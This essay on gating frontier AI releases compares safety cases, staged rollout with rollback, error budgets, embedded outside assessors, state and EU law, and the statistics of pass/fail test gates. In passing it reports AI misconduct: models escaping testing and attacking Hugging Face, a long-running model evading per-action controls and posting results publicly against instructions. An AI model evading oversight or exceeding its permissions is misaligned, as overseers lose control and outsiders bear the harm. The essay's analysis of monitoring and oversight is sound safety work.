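A Risk Report describes the danger without setting a standard that the model has to meet. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the system meets a standard but can choose how to show it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy and transport. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that fixed design rules did not make companies think through the dangers of their own systems. A safety case requires them to do so. The developer writes it before a major decision, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the people who decide.

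The developer has to argue that the system will be safe enough in use. It must explain why its test results make the risk acceptable, not just list the tests it completed. The decision-makers assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. This gives a clear answer in the ambiguous situations that troubled Anthropic, because a company that cannot show whether a model is safe or dangerous has not made its case.

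Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case for a model that the public can use freely, but they do not claim that such a case would be sound.

| Part | What the developer supplies | Example from the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system and the conditions in which the argument holds | An assistant open to anyone with a free account, with another AI watching for misuse |
| Objective | The standard of safety | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths |
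| Argument | Claims that together imply the standard is met | The model is not able to cause serious harm even if it tries, because it stays below a list of capability limits |
| Evidence | Support for each claim | Test results, a report by outside attackers, and forecasts of how better tools will raise the model's abilities |

The sketch includes a margin for the model to improve through a year of better tools and prompts and some further training. Once the model improves beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

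No practical test can directly measure a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, so the developer has to reason from what the model failed to do in tests to what it will not do in the world. A company that only follows its frontier safety framework can apply the framework's capability limits as given, but in a safety case it must also explain why a model below them is safe enough. The argument in the sketch stops working once a model can cause serious harm. The developer must then show that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities that way, and Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

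OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply the idea to training runs. According to 卜's Chinese news account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case documents must cover the model's training, its isolation from other systems and the monitoring of its behaviour. A member of another team then writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers include a senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. The leader responsible for the run answers for its safety case, which OpenAI considers in performance reviews. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

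This arrangement combines human judgement with a binding rule. Training is not supposed to continue without an argument that the reviewers will accept, but there is no fixed score that a run must meet. The rule will be only as strict as the reviewers, and OpenAI was still putting it into practice in September.

Safety cases may not carry over well to AI. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings its own complexity. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers normally draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, specify the conditions in which it will operate, and concentrate on its intended use. But a general-purpose model has a vast range of users and uses, and deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers. Long argues that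 anyone who applies the method to advanced AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems about how intelligent systems work.

Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence from other industries that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the discussion of safety cases for AI nascent.

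### When the developer writes the argument

A developer that writes its own safety case is under much the same pressure as one that has to declare a threshold. It needs a convincing document instead of a particular score, and it can leave out an awkward threat, treat an ambiguous result as reassuring, or assume attackers are less skilled than they are. Each choice may look reasonable by itself. Buhl and colleagues note a long-standing criticism that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write and difficult to review.

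Karnofsky distinguishes a safety case, which a company writes to argue that it has met a standard, from a Risk Report, which only has to describe the risk, whatever it is. By his reasoning, requiring a safety case before a model can go ahead brings back the pressure he wanted to remove. Version 3.0 is consistent with this reasoning. Williams and Freund point out that it drops Anthropic's own duty to produce a safety case for models that can automate AI research, and only recommends a similar argument to the industry. Anthropic's staff can therefore describe a danger more freely, but their description can no longer stop a model from going ahead.

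A written argument has an advantage over a score because a reader can look for the weak step. Karnofsky found that writing up Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards in 2025 showed where the defences were weakest and which parts the case depended on most. Later, when staff considered exempting a customer from the filters, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. OpenAI's dissent report builds on this by making it one person's job to find the fault. But the dissenter and the reviewers with vetoes all work for the company that wants the run to continue. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about Anthropic, which they say is "grading its own homework" except in the few situations that require outside review.

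People who write and read these documents also work to deadlines. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has since left the company. In The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, and says that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

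*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about security months before the company's models escaped from testing. The executives ignored the warning and told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The executives had the warning and the authority to act on it, so better evidence alone would probably not have changed their decision.

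## The case for staged release with automatic rollback

Binding thresholds and safety cases both put the main decision before release. Engineers who run large online services doubt that anyone can know enough by then. Releases have caused so many outages at Google that the company assumes any new release may contain a bug (Hilton, *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, 2017). Thurgood, in *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in the software or its settings.

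These engineers still test new versions. Google's *Canarying Releases* says tests should give reasonable confidence in a version before any user gets it. But a test environment never quite matches the live service, and nobody can anticipate every situation. So the engineers give the new version to a few users first, watch what happens, and make sure they can undo the change quickly.

### A canary release, step by step

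A canary release sends a small share of real traffic, say 5%, to the new version. The rest stays on the old version and serves as a control group. Software compares the two groups on a few measures, such as the percentage of requests that fail. If the canary group does clearly worse, the software stops the release and moves everyone back to the old version. If the groups do about equally well, it gives the new version to more users and compares again.

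In Google's worked example, the new version has a fault that makes 20% of requests fail. With a 5% canary, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%, instead of the 20% that a full release would cause. The fault is also easier to miss, because 1% may look like ordinary noise on a chart of the whole service. Engineers therefore need separate figures for each version. They also need to run both versions at the same time, since a difference between Sunday's traffic and Monday's might only reflect how people use the service at weekends.

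A canary can be too small or too short to find anything. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour will miss them. Google suggests starting with a tiny group and looking for obvious signs such as crashes, then using larger groups for subtler measures. Someone still has to decide how big a difference counts as a failure, which involves the same trade-off between false passes and false blocks as any pass mark.

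A rollback trigger links the comparison to an action. For example, a team might set its software to restore the old version if the canary's failure rate stays one percentage point above the control's for five minutes. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a central Google service that makes such comparisons for many teams, after which the release process can continue, roll back or alert a person. CloudKitchens, a company that runs delivery kitchens, also puts over 80% of its service releases through a canary. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen expect companies to need such checks more as AI writes more of their code.

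When a fault appears, Google's teams roll back first and investigate afterwards. Hilton advises against leaving the new version running and writing a quick fix, as engineers are often tempted to do. People make mistakes when they write code with an anxious manager beside them, and Google has seen hasty fixes make things worse. Nobody treats a request for a rollback as an attack on the programmer. That is a big advantage over the thresholds that worried Karnofsky, where admitting a problem could have stopped a company's work for years.

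Rollback doesn't always work. If a release changes the layout of a database, the old program may be unable to read it. Hilton recommends first releasing an intermediate version that adds no features but can handle the new layout, then changing the database, and only then releasing the features. Engineers can still roll back one version at any stage. Hilton also recommends practising rollbacks every few weeks, even when nothing is wrong, to check that they work.

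### Error budgets

A canary limits the damage from one release. To decide how often a team may take such risks, Google uses an error budget, which is the amount of failure that a service's reliability target allows:

error budget = 1 − target.

A target of 99.9% over 30 days leaves a budget of

0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes

of complete failure. Teams can also count failed requests. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

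Thurgood's example policy, for an online game, uses this figure as a release gate. If the service has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation.

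Suppose a bad release breaks the game completely and the team takes ten minutes to undo it. If every player gets that release, it uses ten of the 43.2 minutes, so the team can make four such mistakes a month without exceeding the limit. If only 5% of players get it, it uses half a minute, and the team can make 86. Releasing to a small share of players first therefore lets the team release much more often.

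Google's *Embracing Risk* describes the usual conflict between developers, whom the company judges by how fast they ship, and reliability engineers, whom it judges by how rarely the service fails. The developers push for releases, the engineers resist, and the result may depend on who negotiates better. With an error budget, both sides use the same number, which the monitoring system measures. Developers with most of their budget left can take risks. When it runs low, they have their own reason to ask for more testing, because another outage would block their next launch.

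The number is also harder to game than a test score, because it comes from failures in real use. The team can still loosen the target, and Google accepts that teams struggling to launch features may do so. This is a reasonable business decision for an online game, since players who dislike the outages can leave, but much less reasonable if the failures hurt people who never chose to use the product.

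The scheme also needs reliability staff with the authority to stop a launch, and using that authority can cause long delays. If an outage uses a whole month's error budget in one day, a strict rule freezes releases for a month. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that this may be unacceptable in practice and recommends at least slowing releases sharply. Even in ordinary software, then, people hesitate to enforce a rule when the consequences are severe enough. Under an alternative in Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, the freeze ends when the month resets, but its length then depends partly on the date of the outage.

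Budgets can also stop releases too late. In a scenario from Google Cloud, a fault slowly increases the number of errors. Engineers escalate it after about seven days and try some fixes, which reach users on day 16 and don't work. By then the team has shipped two weeks of daily releases on top of the fault and can't practically undo them all. Releases stop only when the budget runs out on day 20.

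### Iterative deployment of AI models

AI companies make a similar argument under the name iterative deployment. OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, says it once expected a single moment at which AI would become world-changing, and it withheld its GPT-2 language model because people might misuse it. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. This approach depends on each system resembling the one before it. If a model suddenly gains a new ability, experience with its predecessor may offer little warning.

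In its July 2026 account of its long-running model, OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it must combine tests with limited access, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. Real use also avoids part of the problem of evaluation awareness, because developers can see how a model behaves when doing real work.

During the trial among staff, OpenAI found that its safety controls checked one action at a time, while the model could work for days and reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to review. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones had, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several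 weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging, but the replay used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch new ones.

OpenAI combined a release gate with a staged release for Astra in September. It first delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra then refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because 8.5% still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI also relied on filters and on monitors that can automatically stop suspicious activity.

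The stages could be very short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days". A few days may be enough to notice common faults, but an attacker could spend longer preparing. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026), planned to widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". A Google team can check how much of its error budget remains, but an outsider has no comparable way to tell whether Astra is ready for the next stage.

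### When rollback comes too late

The number of failures in a staged release is roughly proportional to

*f* × *r* × *t*,

where *f* is the share of users who have the new version, *r* is how often it fails and *t* is the time until someone withdraws it. Staging keeps *f* small and fast rollback keeps *t* small. This works well if developers notice the failures quickly, if failures are common enough to appear in a small trial, and if withdrawing the version ends the harm.

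Many AI failures are hard to notice. A broken web server returns an error code, but a chatbot that helps a criminal write malware returns what looks like a successful answer. When models that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to find out, Forlini reports. If an ordinary online service took a week to notice that a release had failed completely for 5% of its users, the damage would equal 504 minutes of total failure (5% of 10,080 minutes), or nearly a year's error budget under a 99.9% availability target.

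A waiting period helps only if someone is watching. In an article for the computing association USENIX, Google engineers describe a system that automatically reduced the computing resources of services that seemed not to need them. In 2021 it received wrong data about a critical service and scheduled a large cut. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone, and the cut caused a significant outage.

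Rare misuse is difficult to catch, however slowly a company releases a model. Suppose one user in a million would use the model to attempt a catastrophic attack. A trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person, so a trial without an attack is almost no evidence that wider access is safe. A trial with vetted security experts is even weaker evidence, because the company has deliberately kept attackers out. Limited access can still reduce the risk, because it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before more people have the model.

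Other harms outlast the release that caused them. During OpenAI's staff trial, the long-running model posted on a public website its solution to a programming contest, although it was instructed to share results only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries built on it. Nobody was hurt, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a working cyberattack.

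Stolen or openly published model weights are the clearest example, because the developer can't withdraw the copies. Staging doesn't help with theft either, since a thief needs only one copy, however few customers the model has. OpenAI added stronger protection and encryption for model weights while it was still assessing whether Astra was Critical. These measures can only work if they are in place before a theft.

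Google's engineers have reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software. They write in the USENIX article that error budgets suited simple web services, but that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, now have "error budgets of zero". A budget of zero cannot guide releases in the usual way, because it provides no warning before a loss occurs. The engineers instead look for dangerous conditions that exist before any accident, such as an alarm that nobody receives.

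OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the same distinction. An ability qualifies for the framework's formal thresholds only if the severe harm it could cause is "instantaneous or irremediable", among other conditions. This means that people would feel the harm immediately, or that there would be no feasible way to prevent it once the event had happened. Safeguards for these abilities must be in place before release or earlier. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that experience from past releases is important for understanding existing risks, but that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. The company therefore does not rely on iterative deployment alone for the risks it considers most serious.

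### Matching the gate to the harm

| Harm | Why rollback does or doesn't work | Suitable gate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, broken or irritating answers | Users notice quickly, and the old version solves the problem | Canary release with automatic rollback, and an error budget |
| Unwanted actions by an AI agent at work | A monitor may stop a session in time, but some actions leave lasting effects | Tests of behaviour and containment first, then limited use with a monitor that can stop the model |
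| Leaks of private data | A shutdown prevents further leaks but cannot recover the data | Strict checks before release, and immediate shutdown after any leak |
| Help with a catastrophic attack | Attempts are rare and hard to see, and one success may be enough | Tests of capability and safeguards before release, then staged access |
| Theft of the weights | The developer cannot recall the copies | Security requirements before the dangerous model exists |
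| Open publication of the weights | The developer cannot recall the copies | A full assessment before publication |

Staged release works best for the everyday faults in the first row, such as GPT-4o's flattery of users after a 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. It takes less work than trying to predict every such fault, and it produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot. But one model can carry the risks in every row, so a developer may need several gates for the same launch.

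A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model through its own servers, where the developer can still withdraw it. The developer would learn about common faults and some kinds of misuse, but less about how safe the published model will be, because people who download the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing.

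## The case for giving the gate to an outsider

Companies usually make their own launch decisions, whether they rely on thresholds, safety cases or staged release. Supporters of outside gates see this as the underlying problem. In the release-day example, the company gained by releasing a model that society would have preferred to hold back, because outsiders bore most of the expected harm. Better tests would not have changed that incentive. Supporters therefore want someone who gains nothing from the launch to make the release decision, or at least to check the people who make it. An outsider could also refuse a company's request to change an inconvenient rule. Nobody was in a position to refuse when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

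Some other industries already give the gate to an outsider. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists nuclear power, banking and meat production among those that use on-site inspection. In an American slaughterhouse, a federal inspector has to pass the meat before the company can sell it.

### What an outsider can do

An outsider can do several jobs, and most of them carry no power to stop anything.

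| Job | Question the outsider answers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | Well established, by agreement with the company |
| Reviewing the argument | Does the evidence show that the risk is acceptable? | Early trials |
| Certifying controls | Do the promised safeguards and procedures exist and work? | Established for ordinary information security, just beginning for AI safety |
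| Blocking | May the model go ahead? | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU; US state laws mainly require disclosure |

Outside testing is the oldest of these. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outside teams examined its capacity for deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other things. The US government also runs tests, and in May 2026 it signed agreements covering models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

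METR came closer to reviewing companies' arguments in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that included non-public information only with the companies' approval. It designed the exercise to run periodically, independently of releases, so a worrying finding would not delay a launch unless the company chose to act on it.

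### Assessors inside OpenAI

Most outside testers have tested nearly finished models through an interface. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company runs its models, including whether it monitors every model.

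In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR carried out the first in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

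In September, after Anthropic had promised to host embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised such evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) lists their assignments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
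| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's work and monitoring records from that run |
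| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |

The assessors' access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concedes that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees.

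If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This could discourage employees from reporting problems quietly. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also needs a formal attestation from OpenAI before it can publish anything based on a conversation with staff, unless it can establish the finding independently. Suppose an employee mentions that a team skipped a test. If Apollo finds no other evidence and OpenAI declines to attest to the employee's claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but not that the team had skipped a test.

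OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information. Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, and both can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This is a large gap because the public has few other ways to learn about those models, and OpenAI's long-running model circumvented its controls when it was in internal use.

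Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The committee will also get the unredacted findings. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the committee as "supposedly" having an effective right to halt releases, so it may be able to act on what it reads. An assessor could therefore alert people who can stop a model, but could not make them do so.

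The protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Some of these rules protect the company more than the public. Charnock and colleagues, for example, discuss cooling-off periods as a way to protect trade secrets.

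They recommend much more than OpenAI's pilots offer. Assessments should run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A developer that refuses a request for information should give the assessor its reasons. Serious concerns should go to the board and, if other mechanisms fail, to a government body. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to host them, but concludes they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. He thinks OpenAI may be retreating to the weaker commitments it made under a White House accord.

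### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed that accord in September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

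The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in December, the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

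These deadlines apply only to setting up an audit. The timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish, and nothing in it requires a release to wait for their findings. Each company also writes its own standards, so if it writes easy ones, an auditor can truthfully certify that it meets them.

An auditor could still discover that a documented control isn't being used, and a board committee would find a written report harder to ignore than an employee's email. The accord could also become stricter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation.

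### What the law can stop

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Developers must also report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. The state does not approve models before release, but the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

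New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

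The European Union's code of practice includes a gate, since a company that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company uses its own risk tiers to decide this, but under the code, qualified independent evaluators should also test the model. Signing is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies whether or not they sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able under the act to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

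The Commission therefore has the strongest blocking power of the three, but companies do not need its approval before releasing a model. It would normally have to investigate and intervene, possibly after release. It also has no direct way to stop a company from training a model or using it outside the EU.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in late May, according to CIO Dive, and Charnock and colleagues listed it among regulatory requirements in September. An annual audit can uncover a broken promise, but a developer may release several models between audits.

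### What enforcement does to promises

A legal penalty adds a term to the earlier condition under which a company keeps its promise to wait:

*spH* + *B* + *cF* > *D*,

where *F* is the size of the fine and *c* is the chance of having to pay it. Before counting any fine or the cost of breaking its promise, the company in the release-day example was $150 million better off releasing. A certain $1 million fine would reduce that to $149 million, so California's penalty would hardly matter by itself. A 3% fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover could reach $600 million, and a 25% chance of paying it would cancel the whole advantage. Even a small fine might matter more than its size suggests, because an official finding that a company broke the law could cost it customers and help people sue.

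Enforcement also affects what a company promises. Suppose a company expects a 10% chance that it will one day want to break a promise to pause, and breaking it would certainly bring a $600 million fine. The promise then has an expected cost of up to $60 million. If the law doesn't require the promise, the company can avoid that cost by not making it, or by putting it in a document that regulators don't enforce.

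Two leading developers now have separate documents for legal compliance and for their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, and keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, a few months after a watchdog complained that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken the company's earlier promises. OpenAI names the new document as its official framework under California law, but says its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

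The split supports the suspicion that companies promise less once someone can enforce their promises. OpenAI's rule on halting development of a Critical model is in the Preparedness Framework. Breaking it would not automatically violate SB 53, which requires a company to follow its official framework. A misleading public statement about safety might still cause legal trouble. The OpenAI compliance document applies mainly to released models and covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that they will evade oversight.

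In other ways, OpenAI promises more in the compliance document. The document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, neither of which is among the Preparedness Framework's three tracked areas. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, it also rules out deployment until further safeguards reduce that risk enough. Much depends on OpenAI's judgement, since the company describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and is still working out how to assess manipulation.

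A modest promise can do more good than an ambitious one if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose an ambitious promise covers every dangerous release but has a 10% chance of surviving commercial pressure, while a modest one covers half of them and has a 90% chance. On average, the modest promise would stop 45% of dangerous releases and the ambitious one 10%. But if lawyers narrowed the modest promise until it covered only a tenth of dangerous releases, it would stop 9%, slightly less than the ambitious one.

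For public releases, OpenAI's enforceable promise seems substantial enough to be worth having. For training and staff use, the worry about shrinking promises seems better founded, because much of the stricter language is in the voluntary policy. Enforceable promises can also change. Under SB 53, a company can change its official framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to break one of its rules can therefore change the rule before California can punish it for a violation.

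### Can the outsider do the job?

An assessor who needs the company's permission to work may not be much of an outsider. Transluce takes no fee, but it hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a broader assessment whose details are not final, so it will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. Its publication terms offer some protection by letting it say publicly if OpenAI cuts off its access, but they do not oblige OpenAI to invite it back.

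Outside assessors can also have financial conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests some independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter accreditation. If companies choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one.

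A weak audit can be worse than none if it reassures people without finding anything. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk and do more to protect AI companies than the public. After an accident, for instance, a company could point to a certificate that covered only its paperwork.

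There are also few people who can do this work well. Anthropic has argued that broader outside review of its Risk Reports is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them, which would show demand. That would take time, and assessors would still have to keep up with companies that know their own systems far better than outsiders do.

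Governments can pay for expertise and compel access, but they are not neutral either. Axios describes the May testing agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation and beating China ahead of guardrails. The government could change course again and approve a risky model to get the technology before a rival. It could also block a safe model for political reasons. Secrecy would make either decision harder to detect. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the government's unpublished rules for frontier models.

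Even an honest regulator may be too cautious. If the risk in the release-day example really were as low as 1 in 10,000, delaying the release would do more harm than it was likely to prevent. But officials do not bear the losses from a delay, and the public will blame them for a disaster they could have prevented. They may block the model because most of the harm from their mistake would fall on others, which is the same kind of reason that led the company to release a dangerous one.

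## How much a passing score proves

Letting an outsider decide whether a model passes doesn't make its test scores stronger evidence. Fixed thresholds, safety cases and staged releases also depend on test scores. In each, evaluators test a model on a limited number of cases and infer how it will behave in millions of others. Part of the error in that inference comes from chance, and evaluators can calculate its likely size.

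### One run of the gate

Suppose a gate gives every build 100 safety cases and demands at least 95 passes, the same percentage that Maiorano required for safety. A build's true pass rate is the share it would pass of all possible cases of this kind. Suppose too that the developer considers a true rate of 92% unsafe and 97% sound. If the cases are independent of each other, a build gets through with probability

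Σ C(100, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 5,

where *q* is its true failure rate and C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* failures from 100 cases. For the unsafe build, *q* is 0.08 and the probability is about 18%. For the sound build, *q* is 0.03 and the probability is about 92%, so the gate blocks it about 8% of the time.

A pass is also less reassuring when more of the builds that reach the gate are unsafe. With the same test and passing score, about 5% of the builds that pass are unsafe if one in five was unsafe to begin with, and about 16% if half were.

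Developers can show the uncertainty in a score with error bars. The usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, gives a build that passes 95 of 100 cases a 95% interval of 90.7% to 99.3%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked such intervals on simulated tests whose true pass rates they knew. With 100 cases, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For a perfect score, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 100 passes can't prove that a model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for 95 passes runs from 88.8% to 97.8% and includes the true pass rates of both the unsafe build and the sound one.

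Even these intervals assume independent cases, while test writers often produce many variations on one idea. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction that divides the number of cases by

1 + (*c* − 1)*ρ*,

where *c* is the number of variations per idea and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. With ten variations on each of ten ideas and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, 100 cases carry about as much information as 53 independent ones.

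Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that Anthropic judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts drew a harmful response, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one.

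### Running the test again

A team whose build fails may simply try again. If each rerun draws fresh cases and any pass counts, the chance of getting through in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the chance on one try. The unsafe build's 18% grows to 33% with two tries, 63% with five and 86% with ten. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. An engineer may suspect a badly written case or a server fault, and people look for such faults much harder after a fail than after a pass.

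Rerunning the same cases helps the unsafe build less than running new ones, and doesn't help at all if the model always gives the same answers. The remedy for chance failures is to count every run. If the gate requires 475 passes across all 500 cases in five runs, the unsafe build has less than a 1% chance of passing, and the safe build has less than a 1% chance of failing. The developer does the same amount of testing as before but can no longer count only the best run.

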